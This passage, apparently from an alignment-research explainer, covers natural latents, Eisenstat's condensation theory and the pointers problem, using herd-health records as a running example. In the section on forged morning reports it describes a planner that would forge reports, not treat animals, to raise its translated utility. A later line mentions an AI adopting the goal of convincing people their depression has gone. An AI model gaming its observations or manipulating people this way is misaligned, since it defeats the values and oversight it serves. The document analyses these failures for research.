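To apply this to two agents, Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions. First, Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in O1 and O2. Second, they agree on how to divide what they observe into O1 and O2. Third, each agent's latent is a mediator in that agent's own model, so it explains all the dependence between O1 and O2. The models can differ in every other way, and the agents may disagree about other observations.

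Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. Conversely, Bob could use O1 itself as his latent, because O1 and O2 are independent given O1. He could equally use O2. A latent that is a function of everything Bob might choose must therefore be a function of O1 and also of O2, which makes it redundant.

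If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same variable up to relabelling. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable.

Alice's value can be carried over to Bob's model if each observable reveals the thing she values (redundancy) and Bob's latent is a mediator. The thing she values need not be a mediator itself, so it need not explain all the dependence between the observables. In the coin example, the median is not a mediator, because the coin's exact bias still connects the batches after we know which side is favoured, but any mediator nearly determines the median.

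The translation is the same composition used for abstraction maps. If Alice's latent A equals g(B), where B is Bob's latent, then Alice's utility function u(A) becomes v(B) = u(g(B)) in Bob's model. If the guarantee is only approximate, v will sometimes use the wrong value of A. By a standard inequality, the best guess of A from B is wrong with probability at most half the entropy of A given B, measured in bits, so a bound of 0.12 bits limits mistakes to 6%.

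The theorem guarantees that g exists but does not construct it. In principle, we could take each value of Bob's latent, look up what Bob's model predicts about O1, and compute Alice's latent from that prediction. This requires a readable copy of Bob's model, which nobody has for a large neural network. The theorem also doesn't identify which part of the network plays the role of B. The only mediator might be the whole internal state, in which case the theorem guarantees only that the concept is somewhere in that state. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents.

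Even with a readable model, computing g may be infeasible. Chan and colleagues point out that entropy ignores how much computation a function takes. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and cryptography depends on them. If Bob's latent is a scrambled version of Alice's, each determines the other, but nobody can unscramble it in practice. *The Plan − 2025 Update* also lists problems that natural latents leave open, including which representations are natural.

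### Which wardens get a guarantee?

We can test the theorem on the wardens' values, using the two batches of reports as observables. For the third row of the table, the morning record also includes a vet's note on whether the first animal is in pain. The probability of pain is one half, independent of the reports. Sedation also has probability one half and leaves no trace.

| What the warden values | Entropy | Left after O1 | Left after O2 | Bound given Bob's latent |
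|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total health, S | 1.5 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.002 |
| The first animal's health, X1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The first animal's pain, noted only in the morning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the first animal was sedated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first warden is guaranteed that any agent that predicts both batches with the same probabilities, and can explain why they resemble each other, has a latent that almost determines S. Because the agents agree on what counts as a favourable report, g cannot swap healthy and sick herds.

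The bound is useless for the other three values. A fact with only two possible values has at most 1 bit of entropy, so even with a bound of 1 or 2 bits, Bob's latent could contain no information about it. For pain, using the larger redundancy error twice, as Wentworth and Lorell do, gives a bound of 2 bits. The bound is weak because Bob's latent only has to explain what the morning and the afternoon have in common. Bob can therefore treat the vet's note as random noise in the morning record and still predict everything correctly. Bob can also keep the total and forget which animal is healthy, as the inspectorate does.

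Splitting the observations differently can help. Lasting pain affects how an animal walks, eats and stands, so video from the morning and video from the afternoon might each reveal it. A brief pain at noon might appear in neither. The guarantee is therefore more likely to cover things that leave traces in many places, but people often care about things that don't, including what happens to one individual in private.

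An important event can also have low entropy, because entropy measures uncertainty, not importance. Suppose a fatal disease breaks out with probability 1 in 1,000. Whether it does has an entropy of just 0.011 bits, so a bound of 0.12 bits would allow Bob's latent to contain no information about the disease, even though a warden may care more about this unlikely disaster than about everything else combined.

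### What happens when someone forges the morning reports?

The theorem's conditions concern what the agents predict when nobody interferes, so they can fail under an intervention. Suppose Alice's latent is S, and Bob's latent is F, the number of favourable morning reports. In Bob's model, F causes the afternoon reports, and their probabilities given each value of F are correct. F is a mediator, and the two agents make the same predictions, so the theorem applies. The function g maps F to S = 0 when F is below 27, to S = 1 when F is from 27 to 73, and to S = 2 when F is 74 or more, and it is almost never wrong.

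If someone now forges 100 favourable morning reports, the expected total in Alice's model is still 1. The morning record no longer contains any information about the animals, so its redundancy error rises from under a thousandth of a bit to 1.5 bits. In Bob's model, F is 100 and the translated utility is 2. A planner that used Bob's model and the first warden's translated utility would forge reports whenever that was cheaper than medicine. Bob's choice of latent is an ordinary one, because the proof relies on exactly this use of O1 (or a summary of it).

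The models do differ in their predictions about the afternoon. Bob's model predicts that forging the morning reports will also produce favourable afternoon reports, and waiting a few hours would show that it doesn't. Requiring the agents to agree about interventions as well as observations would rule out this version of Bob's model, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't include that condition. Adding an evening batch would help if nobody could forge more than one batch, because the other two would still agree. But a planner might be able to forge all three.

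### How much error is unavoidable?

In practice, natural latents are almost always approximate. *Natural Latents* shows that an exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value in both observables with certainty, and the observables are independent once we know that quantity. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) shows how fragile this is, by connecting it to results from the 1970s. Information theorists have measured what two variables share in three ways:

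- the most information that two people, each seeing one variable, can both extract with certainty (Gács and Körner);
- the mutual information;
- the least information that a latent needs in order to explain all the dependence (Wyner).

Each measure is at least as large as the one before it, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. Suppose two vets examine the same animals and record each one as healthy or sick, with both equally likely. If their records always match, all three measures equal 1 bit. If the second vet replaces 1% of the records with coin flips, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the extractable information falls to zero. Every combination of records is now possible, so neither vet can be certain what the other recorded.

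A follow-up, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), works out how small the errors can be. It measures redundancy slightly differently, by how much each view would add to what the other view already reveals about the latent. The two redundancy errors then add up to

I(latent; O1 and O2) − I(O1; O2) + the mediation error.

A latent that carries more information than the observables share must therefore have some redundancy error. For two normally distributed views with a correlation of 0.9, the mutual information is 1.20 bits, but the simplest latent that fully explains the correlation carries 2.12 bits. Splitting this excess equally gives a redundancy error of 0.46 bits for each view. As the correlation approaches 1, this error rises towards half a bit, but it drops to zero when the views are identical. Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy error, but at a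 correlation of 0.9 even the best compromise has errors of 0.18 bits.

The same half bit appears with a die of unknown bias. Two people who each watch a long run of rolls never reach quite the same estimate. Combining their runs doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate, which gives half a bit of extra information however long the runs are. The error in the coin example can still be small because the median is a much coarser fact than the exact bias. For value translation, this suggests that "this coin favours heads" is safer to value than the bias to many decimal places. The half-bit result allows partly random latents. Whether latents without randomness can always do about as well is still an open question, and Wentworth and Lorell have offered $500 for an answer.

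### What if the two agents' predictions differ slightly?

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is harder to relax. A clever AI system would be useful partly because it predicts things that people can't, so its probabilities will differ from theirs. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows by example that even a small difference in predictions can come with a large difference in latents.

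Suppose a cable carries a message of a million random bits and either delivers it perfectly or outputs unrelated noise. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, to the cable being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to it working. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, which is small compared with a million. In Alice's model, the whole message is a natural latent of the input and output, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. In Bob's, the input and output are almost independent, so a latent with no information is natural, and the two agents' latents differ by a million bits.

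One could reply that concepts should behave this way. A commenter on the post compares the agents to scientists with two theories of the brain, whose picture of the whole system might change after they read one short paper about a decisive experiment. Fifty bits is also a lot of evidence, and Alice and Bob do disagree about the cable. The same commenter proposes that a better measure of closeness would take interventions into account, arguing that similar worlds are those in which similar plans work.

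The post offers a partial repair, which constructs a latent by redrawing each observable at random from its distribution given the others. In the cable example, Alice's and Bob's versions still contain very different amounts of information, but they differ by only about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. A similar bound holds in general, though it grows with the number of observables. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows that if an agent mixes several models, and a latent remains approximately natural however we change their weights, then it is approximately natural in each model separately. The message in the cable example fails this test because it stops being redundant as soon as the broken cable gets much weight. An agent could therefore use the test to detect when one of its concepts depends on a confident guess about which model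 is right.

### Who decides how to split the observations?

Chan and colleagues object that every definition of natural abstraction starts from a choice of variables, and that a reasonable change of variables can remove the redundancy entirely. Their example is a pair of particles that are always on the same side of a point. If we describe the system by the two positions, each position reveals which side both particles are on. Physicists often use the centre of mass and the distance between the particles instead, and those two quantities need not share any information.

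The herd's reports have the same problem. Suppose that one vet's record always matches another's. If the observables are the two records, they share a natural latent of 1 bit. If the observables are the first record and whether the two records match, the second observable is always "yes", so only an empty latent is natural. This is the same choice as the earlier one between X2 and D.

One reply is that physical influences spread locally, so there is a natural way to divide the world into regions of space and time. For example, it is more natural to split observations into the morning's and the afternoon's than into one batch of reports and a comparison between batches. Locality makes agents more likely to agree on a split but doesn't guarantee it, since a centre of mass is also a legitimate physical quantity, even though it can depend on matter in several regions.

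They also objected that many of the earlier theorems concerned infinite distances. How fast a gear rotates, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise in another galaxy. This objection has lost some force since 2023, because the 2025 theorems apply to two finite observables and come with explicit errors.

A third objection, which still stands, is that the mathematics Chan and colleagues reviewed picks out all the redundant information at once, without dividing it into separate concepts. A gear's temperature and speed are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of them, and nothing in the definition makes the sum a worse concept. *The Plan − 2025 Update* reports some progress from looking for latents that are natural over different parts of a system, which can sometimes separate, for example, a circuit's wires and transistors. A separate theory, condensation, aims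 to divide a whole description into concepts.

### Do different minds form the same concepts?

The theorems show when a concept must be recoverable from another model, but they don't show that minds will use it. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share concepts, this is almost entirely because the minds are similar. In its example, two agents can flip the colours of pixels on a 6 × 6 grid and have to use short programs. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, while the other scores points for a white border around a black square. The first would probably form the concept "top half" and the second "border", although they see the same grid and differ only in their goals.

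Wentworth replied that agents need a fairly general range of abilities before their concepts converge, but don't need similar goals or senses. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. If capable, general-purpose agents with different goals didn't converge on the same concepts, Wentworth would count that as evidence against the hypothesis. Narrower or weaker agents may use only some of the natural concepts, but Wentworth still expects these to come from a discrete set rather than a continuum. Experiments on narrow systems could therefore also count against the hypothesis.

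The evidence from neural networks is mixed. In favour of convergence, Wentworth and Lorell cite the many human-interpretable concepts that researchers have found inside networks, the success of merging parts of different networks, and a 2024 investigation by Huh and colleagues that suggests modern networks largely converge on common representations. Chan and colleagues add that image networks often contain similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order, and that the chess program AlphaZero acquired some human chess concepts. Against it, they cite three studies:

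- Li and colleagues (2015) compared image networks and found several features that appeared in one network but not in others.
- McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently on later tasks.
- Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on problems from group theory and found that they learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of data.

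More recently, *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) showed that a single language model can keep separate representations of one concept when its training data presents that concept in several forms, such as a fact in English and Swahili or a function in Python and Haskell. The paper doesn't test whether different models converge, but its result matters for the theorem. If a network stores a fact once for English and once for Swahili, neither copy is necessarily a mediator between the English and Swahili texts. The guarantee would then apply only to a larger part of the network's state, and someone looking for a single variable might find only part of the concept.

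Measured similarity also depends on which maps researchers allow, as Sutter and colleagues showed by matching an algorithm perfectly to untrained networks. The studies that found similarities mostly concern visual features and subjects such as chess, not the concepts that people's values depend on, so they don't show whether, for example, two models classify the same things as an animal's suffering.

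A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argues that concepts such as "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" depend on the kind of mind that uses them, so they may be natural for people without being natural for AI systems. The theorem gives a partial answer, because it makes no assumption about how Bob's mind works. If two large collections of human conversation each reveal what a group of people finds funny, then any model that predicts both collections in the same way, and explains what they have in common, must contain that information. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the conditions as a tool for connecting a network's internal concepts with a person's, even though the two could in principle be completely different. However, someone would first have to show that a concept like humor is redundant, with an error small enough for the bound to be useful.

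## Can a whole system of concepts be matched, not just one?

People care about many things at once, and most of these things show up in only part of what they observe. Wentworth and Lorell proved conditions under which a single latent variable must have a counterpart in another agent's model, but their guarantee covers only information that every observable reveals. In his theory of condensation, published in 2025, Sam Eisenstat divides an agent's whole description of the world into latent variables and asks when two agents must divide it in nearly the same way.

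The name "condensation" contrasts with compression. Harwood explains in *Condensation* (2026) that the joint entropy of several variables is close to the average length of the shortest code for all of them together. A code that short tends to mix information about the variables, so a reader has to decode the whole file to learn any one thing in it. Condensation aims for a short description of every part as well as of the whole. Phone books have this property, called local relevance, because a reader can find one number without reading the others.

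### Three ways to file three records

Suppose a warden keeps three records of the herd, which depend on three independent facts, each true with probability one half. Let a be whether there is an infection in the herd, b whether the first animal is in pain, and c whether the second animal has a fever. The morning, afternoon and evening records are

O1 = (a, b), O2 = (a, c), O3 = a.

A condensation stores the information in latents and labels each latent with the set of records it contributes to. L₁₂₃ contributes to all three records, L₁₂ to the first two, and L₁ to the first alone. Three records give seven possible labels, and latents can be empty. The only rule is that the latents contributing to a record must together determine it.

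We can think of each latent as a folder. Someone asks for one or more records, and a clerk fetches every folder that contributes to any of them. The question's score is the total amount of information in those folders. Whoever fetches L₁ also fetches L₁₂₃, so L₁ only has to add what L₁₂₃ leaves out. The score therefore counts each latent's entropy given all the latents above it, meaning those whose labels contain its own label and at least one more record:

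score = sum of H(latent | latents above it), over all the latents fetched.

The score is at least the joint entropy of the requested records, because the folders determine those records. The table compares three ways of filing the same facts, in bits.

| Records requested | Least possible | a shared, b and c local | a, b and c all shared | A separate copy of each record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
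| O2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| O3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| O1 and O2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| O1 and O3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| O2 and O3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| all three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Putting a in L₁₂₃, b in L₁ and c in L₂ answers every question with the minimum number of bits. Putting all three facts in L₁₂₃ works just as well for someone who wants everything, but the evening record then takes 3 bits instead of 1. Storing a separate copy of the infection fact for each record works well for questions about a single record, but someone who asks for two records gets that fact twice.

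The last column shows how much the theory depends on people asking several questions together. If they always asked for one record at a time, there would be no reason to form the concept of an infection. The theory also assumes that the clerk fetches every folder with a relevant label, and it leaves out the work of computing an answer from them. These assumptions are hard to defend as a description of how people think, so the best argument for them is that they lead to useful theorems.

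### When is a perfect condensation possible?

A condensation is perfect if it meets the minimum for every question. The excess over the minimum always has two parts, which we can call repetition and irrelevance:

- Repetition is the sum of the conditional entropies in the score, minus the joint entropy of the latents fetched.
- Irrelevance is the entropy left in those latents once we know the records requested.

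In the table, separate copies waste 2 bits on the question about all three records, because both bits repeat information. Sharing everything also wastes 2 bits, but on the evening record, where both are irrelevant.

Neither part can be negative, so a condensation is perfect exactly when both are zero for every question. That gives two conditions. First, any single record that a latent contributes to must determine that latent. Second, given the latents above it, each latent must be independent of all the others, except those whose labels lie within its own. This is the causal Markov condition for a graph with arrows from larger labels to smaller ones, though nothing in the theory implies that the arrows stand for causes.

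Some records have no perfect condensation. Suppose one record gives the first animal's health, another gives the second animal's health, and a third shows whether the two match. With the original probabilities, any two of these records are independent. A latent that contributes to two of them would have to be computable from each, so it would be constant. We therefore have to store all three records separately, which takes 3 bits. The minimum is 2 bits, because any two of the records determine the third. The method for inferring factors in a factored set also fails on this distribution.

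### Why two perfect condensations agree

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same records, with the same probabilities. For any group of records, each model has a set consisting of all the latents that contribute to every record in the group. The theory's main result for the perfect case is that Alice's set determines Bob's, and vice versa.

Harwood leaves the proofs of the perfect condensation theorems to a sequel, but the argument is short. Take the group O1 and O2:

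1. Alice's collection can be computed from O1 alone and also from O2 alone, because her condensation is perfect.
2. The latents in Bob's model that contribute to O1 determine O1, and those that contribute to O2 determine O2. So Alice's collection is a function of either set of Bob's latents.
3. Given the latents that belong to both sets, which are Bob's collection, the rest of one set is independent of the rest of the other.
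4. Alice's collection is therefore computable from each of two things that are independent given Bob's collection, so Bob's collection determines it.

This is the argument that a mediator determines whatever is redundant, with Bob's collection as the mediator. For a larger group, we repeat the argument, adding one record at a time. Swapping Alice and Bob gives the other direction.

The theorem matches collections of latents, but the individual latents can differ a great deal. Suppose Alice arranges the records as in the third column of the table, with b, the first animal's pain, in L₁. Bob also puts the infection, a, in L₁₂₃, but in L₁ he stores m, which records whether a and b match. Bob can recover the pain from a and m, and his scores are perfect too. Yet b and m are independent, so Alice's L₁ and Bob's L₁ share no information. The theorem still holds, because (a, b) and (a, m) determine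 each other.

### What survives when the scores are imperfect?

An approximate version of the theorem, which Eisenstat calls the objectivity theorem, allows more choice about what to compare. If several chosen groups of records each nearly reveal the same concept of Alice's, then the latents in Bob's model that contribute to at least one record in every group must nearly determine that concept. The bound on the remaining uncertainty adds the doubt each group leaves about the concept to the dependence between Bob's latents that his hierarchy doesn't explain.

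Treating each of the herd's 200 morning and afternoon reports as a separate observable shows why groups help. Knowing one report still leaves 1.23 of the total's 1.5 bits of entropy, so storing the total as a shared latent wastes 1.23 bits whenever someone asks for a single report. But knowing all 100 morning reports, or all 100 afternoon reports, leaves almost none. If Bob's hierarchy leaves no dependence unexplained, the latents he uses for at least one morning report and at least one afternoon report determine the total to within 0.002 bits.

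Larger groups provide more information about a concept, but they also allow more of Bob's latents in the collection, which makes the guarantee less specific. In the extreme case, the collection is Bob's whole model.

### How condensation is related to natural latents

An approximate natural latent always gives an approximate condensation. We store the natural latent as the one that contributes to every observable, and store each observable as its own local latent. The excess for any question is the uncertainty that the requested observables leave about the natural latent, plus any dependence between those observables that the natural latent doesn't explain. These are the two errors in the definition of a natural latent, so the excess is small when both errors are small. The theorem that two natural latents determine each other is therefore a special case of the theorem about condensations.

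Going the other way takes more care. Suppose a limp shows in the morning and afternoon records and a cough shows in the afternoon and evening ones:

O1 = limp, O2 = (limp, cough), O3 = cough.

If the limp and the cough are independent, these records have no exact natural latent. Such a latent would have to be computable from the limp alone and from the cough alone, so it would be constant, and a constant can't explain why the records are related. But storing the limp in L₁₂ and the cough in L₂₃ is a perfect condensation. The pair (limp, cough) is a "weak" natural latent, meaning we can recover it after losing any one record, but not always from one record alone.

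In general, a good condensation provides an approximate weak natural latent for any group of observables, made up of all the latents that contribute to at least two members of the group. It provides an ordinary approximate natural latent when almost everything that some members share is shared by all of them.

This partly answers the objection from Chan and colleagues that natural latents lump all the redundant information together. Condensation separates concepts that appear in different places, like the limp and the cough. But it doesn't separate a gear's temperature from its speed, as in their example, if every observable that reveals one also reveals the other, because two facts with the same label belong to the same latent. Adding a thermometer that shows only the temperature would separate them.

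### Concepts that need many clues

Perfect condensation requires each observable alone to reveal every latent (concept) behind it, which is rarely realistic. Eisenstat has since proposed a looser notion, almost perfect condensation, with three conditions. There must not be too many latents. If a latent contributes to more than some number k of the observables in a set, that set must nearly determine the latent. And the hierarchy must explain nearly all the dependence between latents.

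Eisenstat illustrates this with loaded dice. Someone draws several dice from a bag, and each observation is the sum of one roll of each of two dice. A single sum gives little information about either die, but many sums together reveal how each die is loaded if the pairings vary enough. If two dice were always rolled together, the sums could not reveal which die had which bias. Each die's bias is a latent that contributes to every roll of that die, and a local latent for each observation holds the remaining randomness. The bag should contain a limited number of kinds of dice, because no finite number of rolls determines a continuous bias exactly.

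Low scores guarantee the second and third conditions, but without stronger assumptions, those conditions can also hold when scores are poor. In the herd example, the total is a suitable latent if k is 99, because any 100 reports nearly determine it, but its score for single reports is poor.

Eisenstat also outlines how closely two almost perfect condensations should match. The answer depends on whether they are "well separated", which means that the labels of any two latents differ by enough observables to tell them apart:

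- If both condensations are well separated, their latents match one to one.
- If only one is, the other's latents fall into groups, each of which matches a single latent in the first.
- If neither is, a small set of latents in one model still determines each latent in the other.

Full proofs of these claims are not yet available, and the one-to-one match may need a further assumption.

Concepts of similar sizes are hard to separate. Suppose the observables are the pixels in a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's rough shape and another for a particular branch. To keep the two apart, we should be able to infer the tree's shape without looking at the pixels that show the branch. But ignoring those pixels also loses some information about the tree's shape. This hardly matters if the branch is tiny. If the branch is a third of the tree, it is unclear how much of the tree's shape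 belongs to "tree" and how much to "branch", and two agents could reasonably divide the information differently.

Pictures raise another difficulty, because the number of known pixels is a poor measure of how informative they are. A thousand neighbouring pixels can reveal less about the tree than fifty scattered ones. One remedy is to require that every part of the tree be within a certain distance of a known pixel. Someone then has to choose this distance, and two agents might choose differently.

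A random walk shows what agreement might look like when there is no natural division. A walker takes 1,024 steps, each equally likely to be forwards or backwards. Alice's top latent is the position after step 512, and her further latents are the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Given any of these positions, the walk before it is independent of the walk after it, so her hierarchy explains all the dependence. Bob makes his first cut at step 500. His position there is a good estimate of the position at step 512, because the two typically differ by only 3 or 4 steps, while the walker is typically about 23 steps from the start by then. One or two more of Bob's latents narrow it down further. No single latent of Bob's matches Alice's, so a utility function over her latent would have to become a function of several of his.

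### Condensing a single body of data

Everything so far assumes that the two agents assign the same probabilities to their observables. A second version of the theory replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. This version applies to a fixed body of data, so Alice and Bob need to share the data but not their predictions. Its results include correction terms that grow with the logarithm of the data's length.

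*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a simple form of this version. A main program can look up strings in a list and must print every observation with its location. To score a question, we delete as many strings as we can while the program still prints the requested observations correctly, then add up the lengths of everything that remains. The bookkeeping for the list counts towards the main program's length, because otherwise the lengths of the strings could hide extra information.

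For a picture of two red squares on a black background, a good list has a string for the concept of a red square, one for each of the two squares, and one for the background. Printing one square takes the main program, the concept's string and that square's own string, which is close to the minimum. Printing a single red pixel takes the same three, which is more than it needs, so it scores poorly. The concept of a red square is worth having only because people ask about more than one pixel.

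The simple form breaks down when concepts explain less than one bit at a time. Suppose the data is 1,000 random bits, of which about 70% are ones. The natural condensation has the main program record the 70% and a short string record each bit. Together the bits carry about 881 bits of information, but no string can be shorter than one bit, so the strings take up 1,000 bits. A condensation then scores better if it leaves out the 70%, or if it combines bits into blocks, which means reading more data to look up a single bit. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* credits Eisenstat with an unpublished remedy, in which the main program gives a probability to each possible string and a string's length is counted as the negative logarithm of its probability. A one then counts as 0.51 bits and a zero as 1.74, for an average of 0.88.

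Dropping the need for shared predictions would help with value translation, since tiny differences in predictions can produce large differences in natural latents. But a planner needs utilities for futures that have not happened, and two agents can agree on how to describe a set of data while disagreeing about how their concepts apply to new cases.

### Which values does the guarantee cover?

The best case is a value that shows up in several observables but not all of them. A warden who cares about the limp is guaranteed to find it in any other perfect condensation of the three records, as a function of the latents that contribute to both the morning and afternoon records. Someone could also find it by applying Wentworth and Lorell's theorem to those two records alone, but they would have to know which records to choose, whereas condensation covers every choice at once.

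For a fact that appears in only one record, the guarantee adds nothing. The latents in Alice's model that contribute to O1 determine O1, and in a perfect condensation O1 determines them. The same is true of Bob's. So the theorem's conclusion that the two collections determine each other means only that both agents have the morning record. A warden who cares about the first animal's pain can carry this value over as "pain, as noted in the morning record", but this requires no theory, because a utility function over shared observables needs no translation.

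Values that depend on facts with no observable effect score worse. The visitors' reports depend only on the total, so the second warden, who cares about the first animal, has to store which animal is healthy as extra information. This adds half a bit to every question that retrieves it, because the reports can never reveal it. Remembering a sedation that nobody could detect adds a full bit. An agent that minimised its scores would drop both facts, however much it cared about them.

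One could instead add the question "Is the first animal healthy?" to the list of observables, since the theory doesn't require its starting variables to be directly observable. But both agents must start from the same list, so Bob would already need a variable for the first animal's health, and finding that variable was the original problem.

Condensation also does not cover interventions, because its scores depend only on the probabilities that hold when nobody intervenes. Alice's latent b (the first animal's pain) and Bob's latent m (whether a and b match) score equally well, although they imply different results for interventions, just as X2 and D did. Suppose the herd is infected, the first animal is in pain, and a vet cures the infection. If both agents treat their latents as causes, Alice predicts that the pain will continue, and Bob predicts that it will stop. Bob will therefore overrate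 the cure, even though the translated utility function is correct for every set of records.

A stricter score, which counts each latent's full entropy without conditioning on the latents above it, helps a little because it favours independent latents. If the first animal were in pain with probability 0.3, b would have 0.88 bits of entropy and m would have 1 bit, so b would score better. At probability one half, the two score the same. Choosing between concepts with factored sets relies on the same evidence, which also fails to separate b from m at one half.

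Agents with different observables can use the theory only where their observables overlap. Dropping a record from a perfect condensation leaves a perfect condensation of the rest. So if Bob never sees the evening record, he and Alice can still compare their latents for the morning and the afternoon, and both will find the infection. If they share only the morning record, the infection and the pain merge into a single latent with four values, and neither can be identified as a separate concept. If Alice has only the morning record and Bob only the afternoon one, no theorem about condensation connects the infection in her model with the infection in his.

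## What if the thing valued has no counterpart, or nobody can check the match?

Nearly every method so far assumes that the thing valued has a counterpart. But people's values depend on latent variables in their own models, and *The Pointers Problem* notes that these variables may not refer to anything outside those models. Ghosts and perpetual motion machines probably have no counterpart, and even scientific concepts can lose theirs. A value that depends on temperature depends on the movement of atoms, as de Blanc points out, but an agent with a quantum model may have no atoms in its ontology.

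Watching what people do doesn't solve the problem, because behaviour depends only on a person's estimates, and only on things their choices affect. We can't learn from it how much someone values the happiness of a stranger they will never influence. Asking people to rank an AI system's possible actions has other drawbacks, because they can't work out all the consequences, their models may predict some of them badly, and some actions may not fit into their models at all. A premodern thinker, for example, might have had no way to represent genetic engineering.

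### The ancestors and the calf

A wish that ghosts be happy seems harmless if there are no ghosts, because nobody has to please them. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, gives a harder case in a 2021 follow-up that is also called *The Pointers Problem*. Suppose that someone explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways of pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. Learning that there are no ghosts would threaten most of what they care about. If the person's beliefs already settled how they would react, an assistant could infer that reaction and act on it. This is harder if the person doesn't trust that reaction and would want to think carefully about what good reasoning looks like in a world without ghosts.

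Suppose a fourth warden values money and the happiness of the ancestors' ghosts. In this warden's model, honesty pleases the ghosts, and so does a spring rite in which the family slaughters a calf at the grandmother's grave. The warden values each as much as 100 coins. The warden then learns that there are no ghosts. The herd has one calf and an infection that buyers cannot see. The calf will sell for 100 coins if the warden hides the infection and for 60 if the warden discloses it. If the grandmother had known there were no ghosts, she would have wanted her sister to have the calf.

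The warden could respond in at least four ways:

- Drop every value that the ghosts justified, so that only money counts.
- Keep the behaviour without the justification, so that honesty and the rite are still worth 100 each.
- Reinterpret "pleasing the ancestors" as doing what they would have wanted if they had known the facts, so that honesty and the gift to the sister are worth 100 each.
- Revise in places, keeping honesty because the warden would have come to value it anyway, and giving up the rite because only the belief in ghosts supported it.

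| Action | Drop | Keep | Reinterpret | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the calf and hide the infection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sell the calf and disclose the infection | 60 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Slaughter the calf at the grave | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Give the calf to the grandmother's sister | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Each of the four responses leads to a different action, although all start from the same utility function. A translation method will produce one of them even if its designers never consider the question. Setting the ghosts' happiness to zero amounts to dropping the value. A search for the best-fitting map, such as de Blanc's, would probably keep the rite, because in the old model a slaughter is always followed by pleased ghosts. When no good translation exists, Demski would prefer a method that fails gracefully to one that returns the least bad translation.

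Few people seem to be like this warden. Someone who stops believing in ghosts usually goes on protecting their family, because most of their motives never involved ghosts. But Demski gives a more ordinary example, depression. People talk about it as if it were a single hidden condition that causes several symptoms, whereas many psychologists regard it as a set of problems that reinforce one another. The difference matters for treatment, because curing someone's insomnia improves their low mood if the insomnia contributes to it, but not if a hidden condition causes both. An AI system with the more detailed model might be better at helping, yet have no variable called "depression" to reduce. It shouldn't fall back on the cruder model, and it certainly shouldn't adopt the goal of convincing people that their depression has gone.

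### Models with different inputs and outputs

Wentworth has also posed a harder version of the problem, in which the two models have different inputs and outputs. They may belong to two agents in the same world who don't know about each other, and one agent may observe directly what the other has to infer. In the easy version, both models receive the same data and choose among the same actions, so we can look for latent variables that play the same role in each. In the harder version, before we can translate anything, we have to locate one model's inputs and outputs inside the other model, or locate both in a third. Similarly, a photograph of an unfamiliar building contains plenty of information, but viewers can't tell which part of their own map to update until they know where the photographer stood.

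Suppose one of the two animals wears a collar that measures its temperature and controls a feeder. The collar's model has variables for the wearer's temperature and the feed released, but none for visitors, reports or a second animal. To connect this model to their own, the warden needs a new variable for which animal wears the collar and a rule linking an animal's health to the collar's readings. Say ill animals give a high reading with probability 0.9 and healthy ones with probability 0.1. If the warden knows that only the second animal is ill, a high reading raises the probability that the second animal wears the collar from 0.5 to 0.9. We can then translate a value about one particular animal with that probability attached, as we did for Bess and her worn ear tag.

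The calculation was easy because we assumed the rule that describes where the collar's model connects to the world. Wentworth knew of no existing work that would find such a rule for two arbitrary models. People pass concepts to one another without sharing a detailed physical model, which is some reason to think it can be done. But the theorems about natural latents and condensation only help after the rule has been found, because they assume that the agents already share observables.

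### Which values survive a change of ontology?

In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks how much people's values converge or diverge as their ontologies improve. A reasonable egoist who comes to accept that personal identity is a matter of degree would start to care somewhat about people who are partly the same person as them. This brings their values closer to those of a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's pleasure. Values can also diverge when two people who both refuse to coerce others come to see their own minds as collections of competing parts. One might decide that forcing oneself to do something through guilt is also coercion, while the other still objects only to coercing other people.

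Even the egoist's shift can be made in more than one way. Suppose the egoist can give 3 units of pleasure to a future person who is 60% continuous with them, or 2 units to one who is fully continuous. If pleasure counts in proportion to continuity, the second option is better, by 2 to 1.8. If anyone more than half continuous counts fully as oneself, the first is better, by 3 to 2.

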